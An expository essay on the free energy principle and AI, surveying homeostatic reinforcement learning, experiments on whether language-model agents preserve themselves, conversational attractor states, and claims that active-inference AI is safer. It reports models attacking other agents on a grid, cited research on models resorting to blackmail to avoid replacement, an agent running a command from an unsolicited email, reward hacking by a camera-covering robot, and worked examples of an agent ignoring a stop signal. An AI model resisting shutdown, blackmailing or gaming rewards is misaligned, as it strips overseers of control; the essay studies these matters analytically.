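Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that biology matters for consciousness but thinks the free energy principle is the wrong way to explain why. A male funnel-web spider, for example, can live safely in his den for years, catching passing prey, but to mate he has to leave it and face an unpredictable world. Staying there keeps his body in good order but leaves him without offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose a good moment, so choosing better does not make their later sensations more predictable.

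Seth had argued in an earlier book that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction is not a matter of keeping anything the same. A defender of the principle could count leaving the den as one of a male spider's characteristic states. The principle would then fit the spider's behavior, but only by relying on what we already know spiders do. Godfrey-Smith's point also implies that self-maintenance, which most AI systems lack, is only part of what living things do.

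In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that engineers already use the free energy principle to design AI and are building analog chips and robots with bodies. If self-maintenance is useful, they may also build machines that maintain themselves. Seth must then either define life by such properties, in which case some machines may soon count as alive, or keep switching to whichever properties machines still lack. According to the abstract of *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, hybrids of evolved and engineered material make firm limits on what can be conscious unlikely.

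The dilemma is a problem for a theory that reserves consciousness for living things, but not for the strong reading of the free energy principle. If engineers built a machine that maintained itself, it would fit the principle under that reading.

### Chips and robots

Some existing hardware doesn't separate the processor from memory. A memristor crossbar is a grid of wires with an adjustable electrical component at each crossing. The component's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, stores a weight. Voltages applied to the rows produce currents that add up along the columns, so the grid multiplies the inputs by the weights where the weights are stored. This saves energy because, according to Ororbia and Friston, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic.

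Such a chip could meet the energy condition, and also the implementation condition if its weights were tuned to its own irregularities. Wiese notes that computing in memory also allows more direct causal interaction. But to meet the causal-flow condition, the circuits would need the right pattern of inside, boundary and outside, which a chip that only multiplies numbers for a language model would not necessarily have. The chip would still fail the existence condition, because its continued existence would not depend on what it calculated.

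A robot with an ordinary processor, by contrast, could partly meet the existence condition while failing the causal-flow condition. Suppose it monitors its battery, finds a charger when it runs low, and avoids falls that would break its legs. If its program gave the wrong answers, the robot would soon stop working. Seth accepts that physical robots could have real, non-biological ways of keeping their energy supply and structure within bounds, though not self-production. Such a robot would be much closer to the strong reading than the crossbar is, so the existence condition matters more for persistence than the route signals take through the hardware.

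### What the weak reading requires

The weak reading requires none of Wiese's four conditions. The variables someone chooses to describe must have a suitable boundary, and they must either have a steady state or satisfy the assumptions of the path version. The numbers in a simulation can meet these requirements, as the chain did. The computer as a physical object can meet them too, but its free energy would then concern things like the temperature of the room, not the simulated animal's food.

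A comment in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator does add numbers. Calculating and reducing a free energy score is like adding, so a computer that simulates the process also carries it out. Keeping a body intact is more like the hurricane, because simulating it doesn't keep a real body intact.

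Wiese moves between these two senses when deriving the existence condition, starting from the claim that a self-organizing system must minimize free energy as long as it exists and concluding that it exists partly because it minimizes free energy. The conclusion is reasonable for an organism that burns fuel to stay warm, but it rests on what biologists know about metabolism. The glass of water in its warm bath fits the same description but does nothing to keep itself warm.

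## Experiments on whether agents maintain themselves

To find out whether a system maintains itself, an experimenter has to disturb it and see what returns it to its previous state. Some reinforcement-learning agents have almost no objective except to stay within a narrow range of states, so they serve as a baseline. Language-model agents have no such objective, yet in several recent experiments they behaved as though they wanted to survive.

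### Agents rewarded for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was low surprisal. At each step, their program fits a probability distribution p to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode (one attempt at a game or task). The reward for reaching the next state s is

r = ln p(s)

Because p describes how often the agent itself has been in each state, this is close to surprisal in the free energy principle's sense.

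Suppose in Tetris a square near the top of the board was empty on nine of the ten boards so far, and p treats each square separately. Keeping the square empty contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the next reward, while filling it contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30. New blocks keep falling, so the agent can keep the top of the board empty only by completing rows, which then disappear.

The trained agents played Tetris almost perfectly, about as well as agents that lost reward for dying. They also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated two-legged robot learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and objects flew at it, which is close to a disturbance test. Robots rewarded for novelty jumped off the pedestal.

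Some agents accepted surprise in the short run to avoid it later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the only safe room lay behind doors whose positions changed between episodes. The agent had to pass through unfamiliar states to find the doors, but the safe room was much more predictable. Rewarding agents only for low surprisal did not make them explore enough to find the room, but they found it once Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploration.

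The method depends on an environment that keeps disturbing the agent. In a stable environment, an agent can earn a high reward by doing nothing, so Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games. The agent is also rewarded for staying in whatever states are familiar. When the researchers gave p a checkerboard pattern in advance, which had nothing to do with staying in the game, the agent arranged its Tetris blocks to match the pattern.

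### Agents with a set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning fixes the target in advance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a drive d(H), which measures how far the body's internal state H is from its ideal value, the set point. The reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

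r = d(Hₜ) − d(Hₜ₊₁)

Food therefore gives a positive reward to a hungry agent and a negative reward to one that has eaten too much. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards, and this difference worked best.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing deviations from the set point, provided later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1, then for any path that ends at the set point

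total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total later drive

where the later drive is discounted in the same way. Suppose a body is 3 degrees too cold, drive is measured in degrees, and γ is 0.9. Warming up in the next step earns 3. Waiting a step and then warming up earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Without discounting, both would earn 3 and the agent would have no reason to hurry.

Such an agent can also learn to act before a disturbance arrives. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rang shortly before something cooled a simulated animal. The animal learned to shiver when it heard the bell, which raised its temperature enough to offset the cold. A simple thermostat would have reacted only after the temperature fell.

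Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, gave a simulated four-legged animal a more demanding problem. The animal had to control eight joints and lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. Its body held two nutrients, each with a set point of 0. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 every twentieth of a second, which was one time step, and eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1. If either level left the range from −1 to 1, the animal died and the episode ended. An animal that started at the set point and ate nothing would last about five and a half minutes.

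The reward was the reduction in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The animals were not rewarded directly for walking or finding food, but they learned to do both, and they tended to eat food of the colour they were short of.

Yoshida and colleagues then froze the weights and changed the food so that red and blue balls contained the same mixture of nutrients. Some animals that lacked the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls even when these contained mostly the red nutrient, and ended up with far too much of it. The researchers suggest that this was a habit from training. In a related experiment that gave the two nutrients unequal weight in the reward, so few animals survived some mixtures that the researchers left those results out. The animals could correct a shortage of food, but with frozen weights they could not learn that a ball's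 colour no longer showed which nutrient it contained.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) adds a condition called vulnerability, meaning that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart." The four-legged animal mostly lacks this, since hunger does not weaken its joints. Its death is also mild by biological standards, because the program then starts a new episode with the same weights. The agent maintains a pair of numbers that a programmer chose. Still, those numbers would leave the safe range without its actions, and its actions bring them back, which is not true of the glass of water.

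### Other reasons to act like a survivor

Anyone can read the four-legged animal's objective in its code, but a language model's behaviour is harder to interpret. Its training text is full of people and fictional characters who fight for their lives, so it may write what such a character would do. It may also follow hints in its prompt, or it may need to stay active to finish an assigned task, as the bookshop agent has to be running on Friday to check that the atlases arrived.

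An agent that imitated a survivor well enough could maintain itself, just as an animal's hunger is no less effective for having evolved. But imitation should work best when a situation resembles a survival story, and it may fail when a real threat looks like nothing in the training text. A good disturbance test therefore separates the real threat from the words that usually accompany it.

### Language models on a grid

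Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on the classic Sugarscape simulation. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. A food source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages, give energy to others, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They see only their surroundings and can keep notes from the last three steps.

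Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without telling any of them to survive. However, they told the models in the prompt that agents without energy "die", that they could "attack and kill" others, and how many steps they had "survived". They also asked for the models' thoughts and feelings. The models behaved similarly when the attack was worded more softly, but the researchers do not report a version of the prompt without any mention of death.

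When food was plentiful, the agents collected it efficiently. One GPT-4.1 agent, alone on the grid, gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400. The homeostatic animals would have died of overeating long before reaching that amount. Storing food makes sense if it may run out later, but a player collecting points would also gather as much as possible. In a larger group, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty, which looks more like regulation, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

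GPT-4o-mini agents also reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially. Each descendant used the same frozen model, so the weights could not evolve. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to the human text in the training data, which is close to the imitation explanation.

Two harsher tests followed. In one, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. In the other, a single agent had to collect a treasure in the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or crossed a poison zone, in which case the prompt warned that an agent entering the zone would die soon.

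| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied on the poison route | Complied on the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
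| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but they almost certainly ran six per condition. Every percentage they report is a multiple of one sixth, and their standard deviations for how often agents shared energy also fit six trials. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the prompt added, "You are a player in a simulation game." If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

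The evidence that poison reduced compliance is stronger when the models' results are pooled. Agents complied in about 31 of 48 trials with poison and 45 of 48 without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. It is less certain which models are more likely than others to comply when poison is present.

The attacks do not fit a general survival instinct very well. Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials, which shortened its own life, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. Masumori and Ikegami describe sharing as a way of preserving others, and conclude that every model showed some kind of survival-oriented behaviour. But if attacking, giving energy away and pursuing offspring all count, it is hard to say what would not. They also write that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in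 this test. With no food on the grid, a successful attack could prolong the attacker's life by at most about 20 steps.

They take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its other attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. That is possible, since people also leave a burning building faster than they leave a fire drill. But the rules were the same in both versions, and an agent without energy disappeared in both. The homeostatic animal would respond to its nutrient levels however its world was described. A model following cues in the prompt would also behave differently in the "game", even without a survival instinct.

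Refusing to cross the poison is equally ambiguous, because an agent pursuing only the task might also refuse or look for a way round. Agents that always complied advanced only about 6.7 squares on the poison route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. In Yoshida (2018), agents learned to eat food and avoid poison through a reward based on survival, whereas the language models avoided poison because a sentence described it as deadly.

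An experiment could test whether agents respond to the prompt's wording or to a real threat by giving each agent two counters. The prompt would call one "energy" and warn that the agent dies when it reaches zero, but reaching zero would have no effect. The other would have a neutral name, such as "index", and the program would remove any agent whose index reached zero. Agents would see others disappear and would need enough memory to notice the pattern. An agent that learned to guard its index without instructions would be a better candidate for self-maintenance than one that kept guarding its energy, which would be following the prompt. To rule out the possibility that agents preserve themselves only to finish a task, the experimenters could repeat the test with no task, or with one that another agent would finish.

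### Six agents with a budget

An agent that earns its own running costs would plausibly meet Wiese's existence condition as a piece of software. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to create such agents outside a simulation. They ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Four used commercial models from Anthropic and Google, one used an OpenAI model, and one used a smaller model on local hardware.

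Each agent had a scaffold with a timer that woke it regularly, a store of memories, and access to websites and messaging. The agent could also rewrite files describing who it was and how it should act, and the scaffold loaded these files the next time the agent woke. Every call to the language model reduced a budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death.

The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The only income they report came in June, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues blame the low earnings on both the agents, which were not good enough at sustained work of their own, and websites that require phone numbers and block programs from opening accounts.

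The agents did become more active. Spontaneous messages, which the researchers defined as those sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, were rare at first and rose steeply after late April, when the researchers changed the instructions. The original software's instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and included the line "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this passage and called the agent "artificial life, living in the real world". They also removed a habit of staying silent unless addressed.

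An agent that simply obeyed its prompt would have changed in the same direction. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new description, and that the agents could learn about the project's aims. A timer also still woke the agents, so a "spontaneous" message sent after 15 quiet minutes might have been a response to the timer.

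Some episodes during the run resembled disturbance tests. Early on, the timer woke sami every five minutes, and dozens of wakings each night used up most of its daily budget. The researchers, not sami, solved the problem by lengthening the interval. Sami responded by choosing its name and rewriting its description of itself as a greeting to the next self that would wake up. A repeat of this accident would be more informative in later versions, which let the agents set the interval themselves.

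Another agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Afterwards the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact and to check results instead of relying on claims. This comes closer to self-maintenance, because the agents changed their own files in a way that could protect them from similar trouble. But a careful office assistant would do the same, and the researchers did not measure whether the changes made later attacks less successful.

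Masumori and colleagues observe that a model which is good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own persistence. The homeostatic animals, by contrast, can do hardly anything except look after themselves.

A stronger test would double the price of each call for some of the agents without telling them, and nobody would be allowed to repair anything or pay an allowance. An agent that maintains itself should wake less often, find cheaper ways to work, or earn more. One comparison group would keep the original assistant instructions. If only the "artificial life" agents economized, the prompt would be the likely cause. A second group would have its own costs paid but would be told to keep a charity's account above zero. If these agents worked just as hard for the charity, the apparent self-maintenance would look like ordinary pursuit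 of a task. A third group would have a budget with a neutral name and no mention of death, and would have to discover what happened when it ran out.

### States that conversations drift toward

Language models can also have characteristic states without any budget or threat. In 2025 Anthropic published observations of two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talking to each other with almost no instructions. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or almost empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

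Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state toward which conversations tend to move. Nobody had intentionally trained the model to do this. It also occurred within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which gave the model a harmful task.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states more systematically. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with another model, and represented each message as a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style. Debates between copies started out similar across models, but after 20 turns they had moved to regions of this 384-dimensional space that differed from model to model. A model ended up in a similar region when the researchers repeated a debate with different random choices, and models still separated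 when they had no side to argue for.

One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is less convincing than it looks, and their repeated debates are better evidence. The statistic divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own messages. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and every model scored above 1. But the average squared distance equals the sum of the two groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio can never be less than 1. Two groups with the same distribution would score 2, and half of the models scored less than that.

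These results suggest that a conversation can have something like a pull toward characteristic states, at least for a while, but not that the model is protecting anything. Ko and Geiping mention one possible mechanism, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's mood. If every turn strengthened a tendency by 10%, thirty turns would strengthen it about seventeenfold, without either copy aiming for the result. They also cite work in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions, presumably without anything acting to preserve either one.

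When the copies of Claude could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. If the model were working to reach or preserve that phase, one would expect it to keep talking. Anthropic later showed the transcripts to the model, which described them in very positive terms, but this does not show that the model steers toward the spiritual phase.

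A different partner can also move a model away from its usual region. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Models can also drift from their personas. According to Ko and Geiping, one team found that a Llama model had drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. Another team identified a direction in models' internal activity along which the helpful assistant character that companies train them to play shifts during long conversations, particularly when users are vulnerable or the talk turns to the model itself. If a model maintained its persona as a body maintains its temperature, some process should pull it back after such a shift.

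An experimenter could insert a request to fix a spreadsheet late in a blissful conversation and see whether the conversation returned to cosmic unity afterwards. They could then give the same transcript to a different model to find out what caused the return. If the other model returned there too, the earlier text was probably responsible. If only Claude did, the cause would be Claude's weights. Even then, the experiment would only show that the conversation has a stable pattern, like a pendulum that comes to rest in the same place. To test for self-maintenance, the experimenter would have to add a condition in which the blissful state itself caused a loss, for example because near-empty messages shortened the session. A system that maintained itself would learn to avoid that state.

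### Resistance to shutdown

Some models have tried to avoid replacement or shutdown in tests. Masumori and colleagues cite 2025 Anthropic research in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. They read such results, together with the attacks on the grid, as a sign that language models may already have an impulse to maintain themselves and mainly lack an environment in which to act on it. But their own agents failed to earn a living, which suggests that the models lack much more than an environment.

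Resistance to shutdown is also weak evidence for such an impulse. AI safety researchers have long predicted that an agent with almost any goal may resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Suppose the bookshop agent reads that someone will delete its timer on Wednesday, before it can check that the atlases have arrived. It might try to stop the deletion so that it can still check on the atlases. It might also do so because the message resembles the beginning of many stories about threatened machines, or because it was instructed to let nothing interrupt its work.

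Changing what the shutdown would prevent could separate these explanations:

- If another agent will check the delivery, an agent that cares only about the atlases has no reason to resist.
- If someone threatens to delete a different program that does the same job, an agent pursuing the task should defend that program about as strongly as itself.
- If the instructions explicitly allow shutdown, an obedient agent should stop resisting.
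- If the threat appears only as a change in a configuration file, with no message about deletion or replacement, an imitator of stories has little to respond to.

An agent that still protected its own timer in all four cases, and no other program's, would be hard to explain without something like self-maintenance. (Whether an agent designed around active inference would accept shutdown is a separate question, since its designers can choose its prior preferences.)

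The experimenters should also include damage that involves no person or decision, such as a corrupted memory file or a disk that slowly fills up. An organism has to deal with many kinds of damage, most of them undramatic. An agent that blackmailed an engineer but let its disk fill up until it crashed would be rather bad at maintaining itself.

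## The arguments that active-inference AI would be safer

Some researchers who want to build AI on active inference from the start argue that it would be safer. They claim that its goals would be self-limiting, that it would be less likely to exploit flaws in them, that people could read its beliefs, that uncertainty would make it cautious, and that it would accept correction.

### Who makes the claims

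On 19 December 2023, VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference, published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. VERSES invoked the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. VERSES's accompanying statement, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, presents active inference as the missing step toward such AI and lists several safety advantages.

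The statement builds on *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022). All 20 authors list VERSES as an affiliation, and the company funded all the work. The case for readable beliefs comes mainly from *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, by Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), and all seven authors also list VERSES. The company would benefit if people accepted these arguments, so the arguments deserve careful checking, but they could still be right.

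The strongest wording comes from outside the company, in Wen's *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025). The paper proposes agents that write their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. It contains no experiments, and Wen calls its predictions hypothetical. Wen works at IBM, which also sells AI, but the paper does not promote a product.

### How an active-inference agent chooses a plan

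An active-inference agent has prior preferences, a probability distribution over the observations it is built to expect and therefore acts to bring about. They play the part of goals. The agent predicts what it would observe under each plan and gives the plan a score called expected free energy:

G(plan) = ambiguity + KL[Q(o|plan) || P(o)]

Q is the distribution of observations the agent predicts, and P is the one it prefers. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state of the world, as with an erratic thermometer. Lower scores are better.

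If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, one can also write the score as

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (average of ln P(o))

In this form, a plan does well if it teaches the agent something or leads to observations it prefers. The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to e⁻ᴳ, a rule known as a softmax. (The full rule also considers how well each plan explains what the agent has already observed.)

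These formulas don't determine what the agent prefers. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) explains that a designer can use a softmax to turn any utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, into prior preferences. The white paper describes preferences as defining the "kind of thing I am". Evolution has tied an animal's preferences to survival, but a programmer can give an agent any preferences.

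It is also doubtful that expected free energy follows from the free energy principle. Beren Millidge, a co-author of the white paper, spent much of a PhD trying to derive it. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Millidge concludes that a standard Bayesian treatment does not lead to it directly, and that existing derivations were either wrong or largely assumed their conclusion. If so, designers choose expected free energy much as they choose a loss function, and the physics of persisting systems does not guarantee that it is safe.

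### Goals that limit themselves

VERSES describes goals based on homeostasis, the maintenance of a stable balance, as "intrinsically self-limiting". An agent that prefers a room at 20 °C has no reason to heat it to 30, whereas an agent that earns a point for every paperclip always has a reason to make another.

A limited goal may still justify unlimited effort. The bookshop agent wants only five atlases on the shelf, but it could keep ordering spare copies and guarding the stockroom to keep them there. Expected free energy partly addresses this problem. If the agent's preferences give a full shelf a probability of 0.99 and it is already 99% sure of one, its risk is zero. Becoming completely certain would raise the risk slightly, to 0.01. If the designers had entered 0.999999 instead, further precautions would still reduce the risk.

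Active inference also allows goals that are not based on balance. Suppose an agent can make up to a million paperclips, and its preferences make each total twice as probable as the one below. A million paperclips then scores 0.69, 999,999 scores 1.39, and none scores nearly 700,000. Lower scores are better, so the agent will behave very much like a maximizer. Probabilities must add up to one, so preferences cannot keep rising over an endless list of outcomes, but the designers could set the limit at a trillion.

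A set point limits an agent's goals, but designers can include one or leave it out in both active inference and reinforcement learning. The homeostatic agents of Keramati and Gutkin had a set point and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Active inference's own proponents treat reward maximization as part of the theory. Friston and colleagues call Bayesian reinforcement learning a special case of active inference in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, reward, and almost no preference among the others. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a limit in which only reward-maximizing observations have any weight in the agent's preferences.

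### Goals that change and reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is defined. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. VERSES suggests that active inference could avoid this because the agent's model determines what counts as balance and can change over time, whereas a reward function is usually fixed.

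But an active-inference robot that prefers to observe "no dirt" has the same reason to cover its camera. One remedy is to define its preferences over states of the world instead of observations, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) do in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. The robot must then expect the floor itself to be clean, and a robot with a good model will predict that covering the camera doesn't remove dirt. This is an improvement, but it comes from the choice of target, and a designer could also reward a reinforcement-learning robot for believing, on good evidence, that the floor is clean.

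A model that can change helps only if the changes make it more accurate. Someone may notice the covered camera and give the robot evidence that corrects its model. But the robot might also come to believe that floors are usually clean, since the covered camera never shows it any dirt.

In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) makes a more practical version of the argument, using an imaginary laboratory assistant. A reward-driven assistant told to finish a test efficiently might neutralize an unexpected acid by quickly pouring in a strong base, which could splash. Engineers would then have to add separate penalties for spills, overheating and every other hazard. Wen writes that under active inference, a preference such as "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" is part of the agent's own goals, so engineers don't have to design a reward for each hazard.

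Somebody still has to write that preference, though, and a hazard nobody thought of will be missing from a list of preferences just as it would from a list of penalties. A language model could suggest hazards the engineers overlooked, whether they are writing preferences or a reward function. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers have hardly studied how designers should specify preferences. They also note that many active-inference agents in standard reinforcement-learning environments treat the reward signal as the preferred observation. Those agents' preferences therefore include any flaws in the reward.

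### Beliefs that people can read

Nobody can easily tell from a neural network's weights why it made a decision. An active-inference agent has an explicit generative model of how hidden causes produce observations. In a small, hand-built model, each hidden cause has a label, so someone could look up the laboratory assistant's belief that the solution is acidic, find a probability of 0.94, and see how it affected the choice of plan. Albarracin and colleagues write that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem".

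They also want agents to report on themselves. In their design, one level of the model chooses actions, a second treats the first level's conclusions as data, and a third tracks where the system's attention is directed. A language model would then translate the results into ordinary sentences. As a proof of concept, they cite an earlier simulated agent that could report its own emotional states.

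Labels are most useful when a person wrote them. If an agent learns a model with thousands of hidden causes from raw data, a given cause may not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Wen argues for active inference but agrees that this is a problem, and writes that in complex environments the usual tables of preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights". The white paper's answer is that simpler models with separate factors are easier to interpret, and VERSES proposes building large models out of small ones that people already understand. This may work, but the builders would have to show that the combined model stays understandable as it grows.

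Using a language model brings back part of the original problem. In the design of Albarracin and colleagues, the generative model makes the decision and the language model describes it, so the description could be wrong without affecting what the agent does. They call language models black boxes. In Wen's design, the language model also reasons about the plans. A network could write "I must avoid spills" and choose a plan for reasons that are not in the text. Wen raises this objection against a rival method, Constitutional AI, in which a model might learn to produce safe-sounding answers unconnected to its behaviour. Wen replies that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but does not explain how an equation about free energy would ensure that a network's written reasoning matches how it chooses. One could test for a match by editing a written belief and checking whether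 the agent's choice changes accordingly.

Even so, readable preferences would be useful. If an agent strongly preferred finishing its work to being switched off, an inspector could discover the danger before anyone needed to shut it down. Friston and colleagues also expect explicit models to help people find and measure bias, although they acknowledge that biased data will produce biased systems with any technology.

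### Uncertainty and caution

In the systems the white paper proposes, every message between parts of the agent describes a probability distribution, so every belief includes a measure of confidence. Wen describes the drive to minimize surprise as a kind of "natural" risk aversion.

Millidge, who is otherwise sceptical of active inference, gives a better reason to think that uncertainty matters. An agent that is certain its goal is exactly right will pursue it even in strange situations its designers never considered, while an agent with well-calibrated doubts would hold back. Millidge argues that many alignment problems come from neglecting or misjudging uncertainty about goals.

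But the agent has to be uncertain about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies alignment using assistance games, in which a robot helps a person without being sure what the person wants, and so has a reason to let the person correct it. A preference distribution in active inference doesn't express this uncertainty. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two outcomes, the agent wants each to occur half the time, and may be completely sure of that. Designers could include what the person wants among the hidden causes in the agent's model and make the agent prefer outcomes that fit it, but they would have to add this deliberately.

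An agent can also be confident and wrong. If the laboratory assistant's model allows only for acidic and neutral solutions, the assistant cannot consider the possibility that someone mislabelled the indicator. If someone did, its 94% confidence is unreliable.

Uncertainty can also make an agent bolder, because expected free energy rewards learning. Suppose an unlabelled bottle contains one of two equally likely substances, and an AI assistant can find out which by adding a drop to a valuable sample. Finding out is worth 0.69 nats. The drop has a 10% chance of ruining the sample, and the assistant's preferences give 0.99 to an intact sample and 0.01 to a ruined one. The risk of damage offsets only 0.1 × ln(0.99/0.01), or 0.46 nats, of that value, so the assistant adds the drop. Making a ruined sample much less preferred would stop it, so the agent's caution depends on how strongly its designers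 set its preferences against damage.

Wen gives illustrative scores for the acid example, where a lower number is better:

| Plan | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then neutralize the solution slowly | 0.2 |
| Ask a human | 0.4 |
| Add the base immediately | 0.6 |

The assistant picks the sensible first plan, but asking a human scores worse than acting alone. If the assistant chose by a simple softmax instead of always taking the lowest score, it would add the base immediately about 27% of the time. A designer could sharpen the softmax so that the assistant nearly always chose the best-scoring plan, but it would then almost never ask a human.

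### Accepting correction

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Wen claims that the drive to minimize surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback", but hardly explains why. One possible reason is that a correction is an unexpected observation, so an agent that minimizes surprise will revise its beliefs to account for it. But learning that people want to switch it off doesn't make an agent want to be switched off.

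*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* states the problem more exactly. An agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not cause anyone to press it or prevent them from doing so, and should otherwise do its work competently. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that any successors the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands.

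Suppose the bookshop agent runs on active inference, and the staff send it a stop signal just before it places an order. If it accepts the signal, it waits while they check the order. Half the time they switch it off, and half the time they let it finish. If it ignores the signal, it is certain to finish. The agent will see without error whether the outcome is "off" or "done", so ambiguity is zero and the score is just the risk.

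Suppose its preferences are 0.9 for "done" and 0.1 for "off". The scores are

accept: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

ignore: ln(1/0.9) = 0.105

Ignoring the signal has the lower score, and the softmax gives it a probability of 0.6. With preferences of 0.5 for each outcome, the result is reversed:

| Preferences | Score for accepting | Score for ignoring | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
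| 0.9 done, 0.1 off | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 done, 0.5 off | 0 | 0.693 | 0.67 |

The two agents use the same formula, make the same predictions and minimize expected free energy equally well. They differ only in the preferences someone gave them. The scores are equal when the preference for "done" is 0.8, and above that the agent favours ignoring the signal.

The agent with equal preferences is not corrigible either. If the staff always switched it off after a signal, accepting and ignoring the signal would both score 0.693, so it would have no reason to favour accepting. It also has a reason to risk switching itself off when there is no signal, because finishing the work scores 0.693, while tossing a coin and shutting down on heads scores 0, which is better. Sajid and colleagues explain that such an agent tries to produce outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities, instead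 of always seeking the best one. If the score included only the average of ln P(o), which Millidge identifies with ordinary utility maximization, an agent with equal preferences would be indifferent between accepting and ignoring the signal.

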